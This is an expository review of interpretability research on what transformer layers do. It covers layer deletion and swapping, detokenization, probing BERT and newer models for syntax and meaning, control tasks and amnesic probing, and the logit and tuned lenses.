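In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) either deleted a single layer or swapped two adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. These were smaller changes than in the pruning studies, which removed up to half of a network. They then compared each altered model's predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original top predictions without any fine-tuning.

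That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but not in GPT-2. Swapping two middle layers generally did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues see this as a sign that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

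Deletion and swapping separate at most three regions: a fragile start, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on several further measurements:

| Stage | Proposed work |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens |
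| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and settle the final probabilities |

Lad and colleagues' evidence for detokenization comes from attention patterns. Heads in early layers mostly attend to nearby tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. They also found heads that seem to join the pieces of a word. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one head in layer 2 links the last token of a long word such as "refurbishments" most strongly to the word's first token, but shows no such pattern on unrelated tokens.

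To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank". Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. At that depth the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens, so the model had information about meaning that it had not yet turned into a prediction. These results are evidence about what researchers can decode, and the paper relies mainly on earlier work for the causal role of these layers.

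The evidence for prediction ensembling comes from individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding shows which tokens it promotes. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers them. Across 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle and were most common at about 85% of depth. Logit-lens readings approached the final prediction fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. In GPT-2 XL, probes that combined several of these neurons predicted whether the next token ended in "-ing" better than single-neuron probes did. This shows that the neurons jointly carry this information, but nobody removed them to see whether the prediction changed.

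In the last layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLP updates get larger, which Lad and colleagues interpret as residual sharpening. To test this stage, they also made the model run a block of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half made the final probabilities more concentrated. But the second half contains both prediction ensembling and residual sharpening, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

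The swaps provide some evidence for a boundary between the second and third stages. Lad and colleagues compared each MLP's output before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the region they assign to feature engineering, a moved MLP's output was closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own original output. From about halfway through the layers, it stayed close to its own original output and was nearly perpendicular to its neighbours' outputs. The later layers therefore appear more specialised than the earlier ones, which appear partly interchangeable. They acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

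### Closer tests of detokenization

Detokenization has since had the most detailed tests of the four. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied it in the 12-layer GPT-2 using mainly the model's weights. In the first layer, the hidden state at each position is just the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. The score that decides how strongly token i attends to an earlier token j therefore splits into six terms, here without the scaling from normalisation:

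score = eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + beⱼ + bpⱼ

W and b are the attention head's weights. The first term depends only on the two tokens, so it shows which pairs the head links regardless of position. When the current token is "iens", head 7 scores "sap" highest of all 50,257 tokens, which completes "sapiens". Across the vocabulary, this term scored 0.88 at identifying tokens that often precede the current one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 1, which mostly links a token to itself, scored 0.40. Together, the two terms that depend only on position give nearby tokens higher scores. Head 7 therefore gives higher scores to tokens that are both related to the current one and close to it, as joining word pieces requires.

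This finding contradicts Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as a function of the current token alone, at least in GPT-2. It explains only part of how the model joins tokens into words, because attending to "sap" does not by itself build a representation of "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues also note that they have not explained how the model avoids joining words that are already complete.

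Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to test the joining step. They split words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token into two tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the split and intact versions near the end of the network. The two versions produced the same top next token 78% of the time for the fifth of words with the highest similarity, compared with 24% for the fifth with the lowest, so the similarity does track the output.

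Some splits worked much better than others, so Busigin and Pinter patched parts of a successful run into a failed one. To isolate attention, they used pairs with the same last token, such as "po" + "or" (0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). Patching layer 1's attention output at the second token moved the result 53% of the way towards "poor". A comparable patch had about an eighth of the effect for ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". To isolate the MLP, they used pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". For these pairs, patching layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching its MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

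Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer. In the first layer of Llama2-7B, the token positions exchange almost no information relevant to joining words. If the same is true of other models, the severe damage from deleting the first layer is weak evidence for detokenization. The damage fits better with a different suggestion by Lad and colleagues, that the first layer works as an extension of the token embeddings.

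The two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but over different numbers of layers. In models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, 1–5 layers closed 80% of the gap. In models that add a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, the same change took 5–10 layers. Neither model size nor training data separated the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token immediately, but they have not tested this.

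The number of layers also depends on how many tokens the word has. Llama2-7B had largely joined two-token words by layer 2 but six-token words only by layer 6. A fixed boundary for the detokenization stage would therefore be wrong for some words, even within one model. The method compares a split word with its intact version, so it cannot show whether the same steps apply to names and rare words that the tokenizer always splits.

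### Tolerant middle layers and compensation

Middle layers appear much more important when researchers measure their effect on later layers than they did when Lad and colleagues deleted them. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same measure D as Csordás and colleagues to map how each layer affects later ones on GSM8K problems. They made two maps by skipping a layer, either throughout or only while the model read the prompt. They made two more by subtracting a layer's update from the input of a single later layer, either at all positions or only at those the model had generated. In all four maps, the largest disturbances tended to come from middle layers.

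The results are compatible because the studies measured different things on different material. Lad and colleagues counted how often the top token changed in ordinary text, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how much later layers' updates changed on maths problems. A large D could mean that the later layers lost an input they needed, or that they adjusted to make up for the missing layer. In the second case, the changed updates help preserve the output.

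Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads and measured accuracy, which tests more directly what the output depends on. They ranked heads by how much information their activity over time carried only in combination with other heads. In Gemma3-12B, removing the highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it moderately, and removing the lowest-ranked heads had the least effect. In Qwen3-8B, the high-ranking heads are most concentrated in the middle layers. This is some evidence that the middle layers matter for reasoning, although the heads' location could matter as much as the property used to rank them.

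Deleting layers one at a time can fail to reveal a necessary contribution. Suppose "Seattle" finishes 3 points ahead of "Portland", with layers 20 and 25 each adding 2 points to the lead and the rest of the network subtracting 1. Deleting either layer leaves "Seattle" ahead by 1, so both look dispensable, but deleting both puts "Portland" ahead. If layer 25 compensates for a missing layer 20 by adding 4 points instead of 2, deleting layer 20 doesn't change the lead at all.

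Lad and colleagues propose that the residual stream encourages this kind of backup by letting several paths contribute to the same prediction, but they do not measure it directly. Busigin and Pinter measured something similar across token positions. In longer words, the middle pieces help relay information from the first piece to the last. Corrupting all the middle pieces of a word at once did 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from corrupting each one separately, because each piece had partly compensated for the loss of the others. Backup would also produce the sudden collapse that Gromov and colleagues saw after removing many layers, although the collapse could equally mean that they had reached a layer with no substitute.

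Even without compensation, a high average can hide a layer's role. If a layer matters for only one token in fifty, deleting it could still leave 98% of the model's top predictions unchanged while ruining every calculation that depends on it. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value of D over all tokens and prompts instead of the average because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases that need a deep computation.

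## Syntactic and semantic layers in BERT and later models

Deleting or swapping layers shows how much the output depends on them, but not whether they process grammar or meaning. The labels "syntactic" and "semantic" come mainly from probes, and one study of BERT did the most to spread them. BERT is an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. Unlike in a decoder-only model, each position can use the words after it as well as those before it.

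Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the order of the traditional language-processing pipeline, which starts with word classes and sentence structure and goes on to meaning. Their tasks included the following, listed in the order in which they turned up in the layers:

| Task | Example, from "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board" |
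|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | "join" is a verb |
| Parsing | "Pierre Vinken" is the subject of "join" |
| Named entities | "Pierre Vinken" is a person |
| Semantic roles | Vinken does the joining, and the board is what he joins |
| Coreference | a later "he" refers to Vinken |

### How the pipeline study measured depth

Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained classifiers for each task. Each classifier received the hidden states for one or two spans of text and predicted a label, such as the grammatical relation between two spans.

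In one version the classifier could draw on all layers at once. Its input was a weighted sum of hidden states,

s(0)·h(0) + s(1)·h(1) + … + s(L)·h(L)

with weights that add up to one and that training sets separately for each task. The average layer number under these weights, Σ l·s(l), indicates which layers the classifier relied on most.

They also trained a series of classifiers with access to more and more layers: layer 0 alone, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from adding layer l is Δ(l) = score(0…l) − score(0…l−1), and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

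expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose a probe scores 70% with layer 0 alone, 85% after adding layer 1, 90% after adding layer 4 and 92% after adding layer 10, with no gains in between. Its expected layer is (1×15 + 4×5 + 10×2) / 22 = 2.5, although nothing improved at layer 2 or 3 and some examples needed layer 10. The measure also can't detect when later layers lose information, because each classifier can still use all the lower layers. A property that fades after layer 1 can therefore have the same expected layer as one that stays decodable to the top.

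Part-of-speech information had the lowest expected layer, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) places dependency syntax, the relations between a word and the words that depend on it, in layers 5–6.

These positions are averages over many examples, and individual sentences could depart from them. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the classifiers had settled on Toronto's semantic role, the one being beaten, by layer 2 or 3, but changed its entity type from place to organisation (the team) only in layers 3–7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the order was closer to the pipeline. A part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3–5, an entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4–5, and the semantic role of agent became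 a candidate in layers 6–9. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can use higher-level information to revise low-level decisions, so their paper doesn't support a strict sequence of stages.

### Sentences with longer dependencies

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the findings but disputed the explanation. They suspected that some tasks appear in later layers because their examples span more text. For each example, they measured context length, the distance from the first to the last token that the prediction involves. Recognising a two-word name spans only two tokens, whereas linking "he" to a name may span thirty.

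Including examples with longer contexts raised the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependency parsing and relation classification. Differences in context length could even reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose named entities have an expected layer of 3.5 in short examples and 5.5 in long ones, while dependencies have 3.0 and 5.0. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths, but in a dataset with only short entities and long dependencies, they seem to come later, at 5.0 against 3.5. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT-base. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of context lengths, but a dataset with entities of 3–5 tokens and dependencies of nine or more reversed the order.

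Varying the mix of lengths for each of seven tasks could produce 196 different rankings. In less extreme comparisons, giving two tasks the same distribution of lengths could widen the gap between them by 1.24 layers or narrow it by 0.73 layers (86% of the gap in that case).

The order still shows some regularity after allowing for length. The 196 orders are about 4% of the 5,040 possible for seven tasks. But this could be because BERT combines nearby words before distant ones. Syntax would then tend to come before coreference because syntactic relations are usually shorter, and a long grammatical dependency could come after a short semantic one. This also fits Lad and colleagues' finding that early attention heads mostly attend to nearby tokens.

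### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy can come partly from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

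Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an older network with two layers that take context into account. A linear probe on the first of these layers scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's added flexibility improved accuracy almost entirely on the random tags. Tenney and colleagues also used flexible probes of this type on BERT.

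Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison between layers. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which earlier researchers had taken to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, from which a probe can guess the tag. Probes on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors also reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across probes and tasks, but in their own results for dependency relations, the simpler probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

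Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as evidence that the hidden state encodes the property, but critics have questioned how well a control task can establish this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the random task looks nothing like language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, whereas the control gives each word one fixed tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot help a probe learn random tags. A hidden state that identifies its word makes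 those tags easier to learn, so low selectivity can reflect the hidden state as well as the probe.

Researchers have since adapted the control to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Slobodkin and colleagues similarly controlled for context length by making separate comparisons within each range of lengths.

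Description-length probing takes a different approach and counts the complexity of the probe as a cost. Imagine that a sender has to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender can transmit a probe, plus the information needed to correct its predictions:

description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

A label adds 0.04 bits to the description length if the probe gives it a probability of 0.97, and a full bit if the probability is 0.5. A probe may predict thousands of random tags perfectly by memorising them, but describing that probe takes many bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this measure to Hewitt and Liang's data and tasks, and reports that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't require tuning the probe. Description length is a better measure of how easily a probe can extract a property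 from a layer, but not of whether the model uses that property.

### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

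One experiment removed properties from BERT's final hidden states in a setting where the model could see the word it had to predict. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
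| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could decode where phrases start and end far better than chance, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them a great deal. When BERT could not see the word and had to infer it from context, most of the damage was to function words. Accuracy dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and BERT predicted words such as "rotate" and "say" in place of words such as "and" and "of".

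Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels matter too, but this is less certain. To remove the labels, they had to delete 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 at random did almost as much damage. When the word was hidden from BERT, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, which by the study's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels. Across the six properties tested, which also included finer part-of-speech tags, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six data points can't rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that BERT uses a property.

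If removing a property from the final hidden state has no effect, an earlier layer may still have used it. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the removal at each layer and let the rest of the network run. When the word was masked, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers, at layers 5 and 7 for starts and layer 6 for ends, although the loss for starts was small. Named entities mattered most at layer 4. Part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although a probe could decode it accurately only towards the last layers. Removal therefore did not always do the most harm at the layers where the property was easiest to decode.

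With the word visible, removing part-of-speech information caused the largest loss at layer 11, 41 points, although probes could decode it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. This contradicts the idea that BERT deals with parts of speech in its early layers. Named entities also mattered most at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points, which fits the pipeline better. The comparison isn't exact, because Elazar and colleagues used the 12-layer BERT and compared it with results for the 24-layer version. But both of their settings used the same network, and the most important layer for part of speech was 3 with the word hidden and 11 with it visible. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT with the words visible, whereas BERT is trained to predict hidden ones.

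Later layers could also restore what the researchers had removed. When the word was visible, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in subsequent layers by only 6–13 percentage points. Removing it from a layer in the second part of the network lowered accuracy by 17–46 points. When the word was hidden, removing part of speech at layer 2 kept accuracy in all later layers between 33% and 42%, not far above the 32% from guessing. This suggests that the later layers depend on something already present at layer 2, even though a probe cannot yet read the part of speech well there.

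The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and the deleted directions may also carry correlated properties, such as the word's position in the sentence. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Word prediction recovered fully for part of speech when the word was hidden, but largely failed to recover for dependency labels. The test is imperfect because the retrained model could have learned to use the labels in a new way.

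### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Most of the newer evidence on decoder-only models concerns decodability and similarity. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 pairs of short sentences. Some pairs had the same sequence of word classes but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". In others, one sentence paraphrased the other. They scored each layer by finding each sentence's nearest neighbour and checking how close the partners of those two sentences were. A score of 1 means the neighbours match perfectly, and 0 means there is no relation.

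In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity score for sentences with the same syntax stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the hidden states of the last six tokens in order. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower again only at the last layer. The high early score for syntax doesn't necessarily mean that the model has parsed the sentences. Many words belong mostly to one part of speech, so two sentences with the same parts of speech in the same positions could score as similar just because of their word embeddings.

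Acevedo and colleagues then built an average vector for each type of information. Averaging sentences with the same word classes should cancel their different meanings and leave the shared syntax, S. Averaging translations of one sentence into six languages should leave the shared meaning, T. To remove the syntactic part from a sentence vector X, they subtracted its projection onto S:

X − (X·S / |S|²) S

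They removed meaning in the same way with T. Each removal generally lowered the matching similarity more than removing a randomly chosen average of the same kind did, and for meaning this was clearest in the central layers. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in those layers, so most of what the vectors contain remains unexplained.

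Removing meaning barely affected syntactic similarity, while removing syntax noticeably reduced the similarity of paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues interpret this as an asymmetry, with syntax more independent of meaning than meaning is of syntax. In their probes, however, removing syntax at the best layer raised the rate at which a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches from 85% to 90%, while cutting the accuracy of a classifier for word-class sequences from 85% to 10%. Removing meaning lowered the paraphrase-match rate to 66% and left the classifier's accuracy at 85%. Both tests show a separation between the two types of information, but the asymmetry depends on how one measures similarity of meaning.

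Acevedo and colleagues call these subtractions ablations, but they didn't intervene while the model was generating text, so their results don't show whether DeepSeek-V3 uses either average to choose its next word. The depth profile also varied somewhat between models. In Gemma3-12B, the similarity of paraphrases peaked earlier and then dipped. Acevedo and colleagues relate their result to 2025 papers by Cheng et al. and Skean et al., which also point to deeper linguistic processing in the central layers.

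### Neurons that follow the rhythm of sentences

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, looked for syntax in individual MLP neurons with a method from brain research. They strung together four-word sentences in which the first two words and the last two words each form a phrase. At an assumed rate of four words per second, a new phrase starts twice a second and a new sentence once a second. The activity of a neuron that tracks phrases should therefore repeat at 2 Hz, and that of a neuron that tracks sentences at 1 Hz.

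An and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, GLM-4 and two generations each of Gemma and Llama, and report that the models process syntax in analogous layers. But clear differences between layers appeared only after a second selection step. The first step selected neurons whose rhythm was stronger than in shuffled data, and these were spread almost evenly over all layers. The second kept only those whose difference in response from a control was more than two standard deviations above the average. A layer with few neurons above this cutoff may still contain many that respond more weakly.

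The control scrambled the order of words within sentences, which removes the phrases but also any regular cycle of word classes. If the sentences ran adjective, noun, verb, noun, for example, a neuron that responds only to nouns would be active on every second word, which is the phrase rate. The method is therefore better at finding neurons that are sensitive to regular word order than at showing that they represent phrase structure. It also doesn't test whether the neurons affect the output.

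### From single words to analogies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested a finer version of the semantic label, in which deeper layers represent more abstract meaning. Linear probes on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B predicted properties of short texts:

- Features of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to decode at layers 2–7.
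- Relations between two items, such as whether a church and an organ go together, peaked at layers 8–12.
- The validity of four-item analogies ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken") peaked at layers 10–15.

The progression is fairly orderly, but it doesn't run from syntax to semantics. Bogdan also probed grammar, and past, present and future tense were easiest to distinguish at layers 3–5, in the same range as the meanings of single words. The contrast between simple and perfect tenses rose until layer 14 and then plateaued. Bogdan considered the grammar results inconclusive. If they hold up, the number of words the model has to combine may predict a property's depth better than whether the property belongs to grammar or meaning.

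Another experiment added about 100 words of identical filler after the short texts and probed the last word of the filler. The same properties were then easiest to decode in later layers, although the relations were no more abstract. As in Slobodkin and colleagues' work on BERT, distance in the text affected the depth at which a property appeared. Bogdan suggests that deeper layers may compress information from a wider stretch of text without making it more abstract.

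The progression was also less orderly in a larger model. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12–16 and 25–33, so neither range alone can be called "the semantic layers". Bogdan speculates that the network has one hierarchy for local meaning and another for wider context, or that it uses wider context to update what it computed at the first peak.

### Decoded, computed or used

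The label is most defensible as a claim about decoding, if it names the model, the task and the length of the text. For example, it is well supported that linear probes decode relations between two items best at layers 8–12 of Llama-3.2-3B in short texts. Calling those layers "semantic" also implies that relations would be easiest to decode there in longer texts, which Bogdan's filler experiment contradicts.

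To say that a layer computes a property, researchers would need to show that its attention or MLP adds something that wasn't already in the hidden state. A rise in probe accuracy is only suggestive, because the layer may have rearranged existing information so that a linear probe can find it. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information at layer 2 had lasting effects, even though probes could read it well only in much later layers. Busigin and Pinter came closer to identifying a computation by patching attention and MLP outputs, but they studied how the model joins word pieces, which happens before most of what people call syntax.

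Direct evidence shows that BERT uses a few properties at particular layers, though the layer changed when the word became visible. For decoder-only models, the studies by Acevedo, An and Bogdan describe where syntax and meaning are present in the hidden states, but none removed a property and then let the model predict the next word.

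## Reading a next-token guess from each layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe can look only for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. The logit lens requires no such choice and no training, because it turns any hidden state into next-token probabilities with parts the model already has. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it in a blog post about GPT-2. The method treats layer l as if it were the last one:

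logit lens(h(l)) = softmax( unembedding × norm[h(l)] )

The model computes its scores from h(l) plus everything the later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero. No layers follow the last one, so at that layer the lens gives the model's actual output.

### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and displayed the readings as a table. Each column is a token position, each row is a layer, and each cell contains the highest-scoring token at that point. An outline marks the cells that agree with the model's final choice. Following a column from early layers to late ones shows how the top token changes with depth.

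Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million", and the model finally predicted a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

nostalgebraist describes the general trend as nonsense in very early layers, then shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, and adds that some of these phases are sometimes absent. In most columns, the model's final choice already ranked high by the middle layers. This description rests on a handful of passages, with no count of how often each phase occurs.

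One of the examples also shows what the lens can miss. The prompt first mentions that "plasma" can refer to a state of matter, then breaks off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" next, but the lens ranked that word low at the final position until the very last layers. The word stayed fairly high in the ranking at the position of the first "plasma" until well into the network. The model had kept the information it needed to copy the word at that earlier position. nostalgebraist warns that hidden states probably also contain information that no ranking of tokens reveals.

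### The assumption of shared coordinates

The logit lens works only if every layer uses the same coordinates as the unembedding. nostalgebraist points out that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the hidden state at every layer. The lens readings would then be meaningless, even though no information was lost. Residual connections and weight decay make shared coordinates plausible but don't guarantee them. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state as it is, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

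Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails on some models. For one passage, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. An extended version that also runs the model's last layer before the unembedding helped only partly.

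Even when the readings look sensible, they can favour some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token v over a large body of text, once for the model's final output, p(v), and once for the lens at layer l, q(v). They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages:

bias = Σ p(v) log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

The result is zero if the averages match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, as a geometric average weighted by p. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

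This bias makes it risky to interpret a lens curve as the model revising its prediction. An observer who hasn't seen the evidence should not be able to predict which way a rational forecaster's estimates will move. With a biased lens, an observer can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers without seeing the prompt.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applies the logit lens to a language model with an added image input, checking whether "dog" or "cat" scores higher on each patch of an image. On six images that contained a cat and no dog, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45. Without these control images, a high score for "dog" on pictures of dogs would have looked like recognition at those layers.

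### Deriving the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens by correcting two faults of the logit lens. One is that the logit lens replaces all later updates with zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, a better replacement is a constant vector b(l), which the researchers learn separately for each layer:

softmax( unembedding × norm[h(l) + b(l)] )

Suppose that, ignoring normalisation, a hidden state gives "Garland" a score of 2, "Seattle" 1 and "the" 0. Suppose also that later layers on average subtract 3 from the score for "Garland" and add 5 to the score for "the". The logit lens gives "Garland" as the top token. The corrected lens includes these average changes, so its scores are −1, 1 and 5, and its top token is "the". Over many prompts, the corrected lens will agree with the model more often, because models output "the" far more often than "Garland". But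 on this prompt, "the" ranks first only because of the correction.

The other fault is that the coordinates drift. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier coordinates that account for most of the variation in the hidden states. When Belrose and colleagues removed them, the pattern of variation still changed steadily with depth. In many models it also changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes. They therefore added a matrix A(l) that can rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates:

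tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax( unembedding × norm[A(l)h(l) + b(l)] )

A matrix plus a constant is called an affine map. Training leaves the model's own weights fixed and adjusts A and b to minimise

average over text of KL( model's final output ‖ tuned lens output at layer l )

The map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens and changes only where doing so improves the match to the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens for 250 steps, on about 65 million tokens in total.

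The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, and far less bias towards particular tokens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives exact figures for a 12-layer model, as the share of 204,800 tokens for which the top reading was the actual next token:

| Layer (counting from 0) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
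| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens's affine map cannot remove every mismatch. Some models use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that the tuned lens matches the final output less well in the early layers of such a model than in those of a model with separate matrices. An early layer may therefore look less informative partly because the model shares one matrix for both steps.

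### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A trained lens could rely on directions in the hidden state that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output. They removed a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with the average over many texts. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the effect on the lens and the effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model.

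They also tested whether the lens's output and the model's change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with their values from a different text, then compared how the lens's probabilities and the model's shifted. The shifts agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

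These results are good evidence that the matrix A picks up directions the model uses. But both tests change h and keep b fixed, so they can't show whether the top token in a particular reading comes from the hidden state or from the constant b. The correlation of 0.89 also comes from a layer three quarters of the way up, where the hidden state already contains much of what the model needs for its prediction.

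### Answers the model has not computed yet

Another problem is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. That output also reflects the work of the layers after l, so the lens scores better if it can predict the results of that work. Belrose and colleagues argue that this training doesn't reward the lens for learning information beyond what the model has learned, whereas an ordinary probe trains on correct labels and can learn to solve a task that the model can't. Their argument is right about the model as a whole, but it doesn't rule out the lens learning to do some of the later layers' work.

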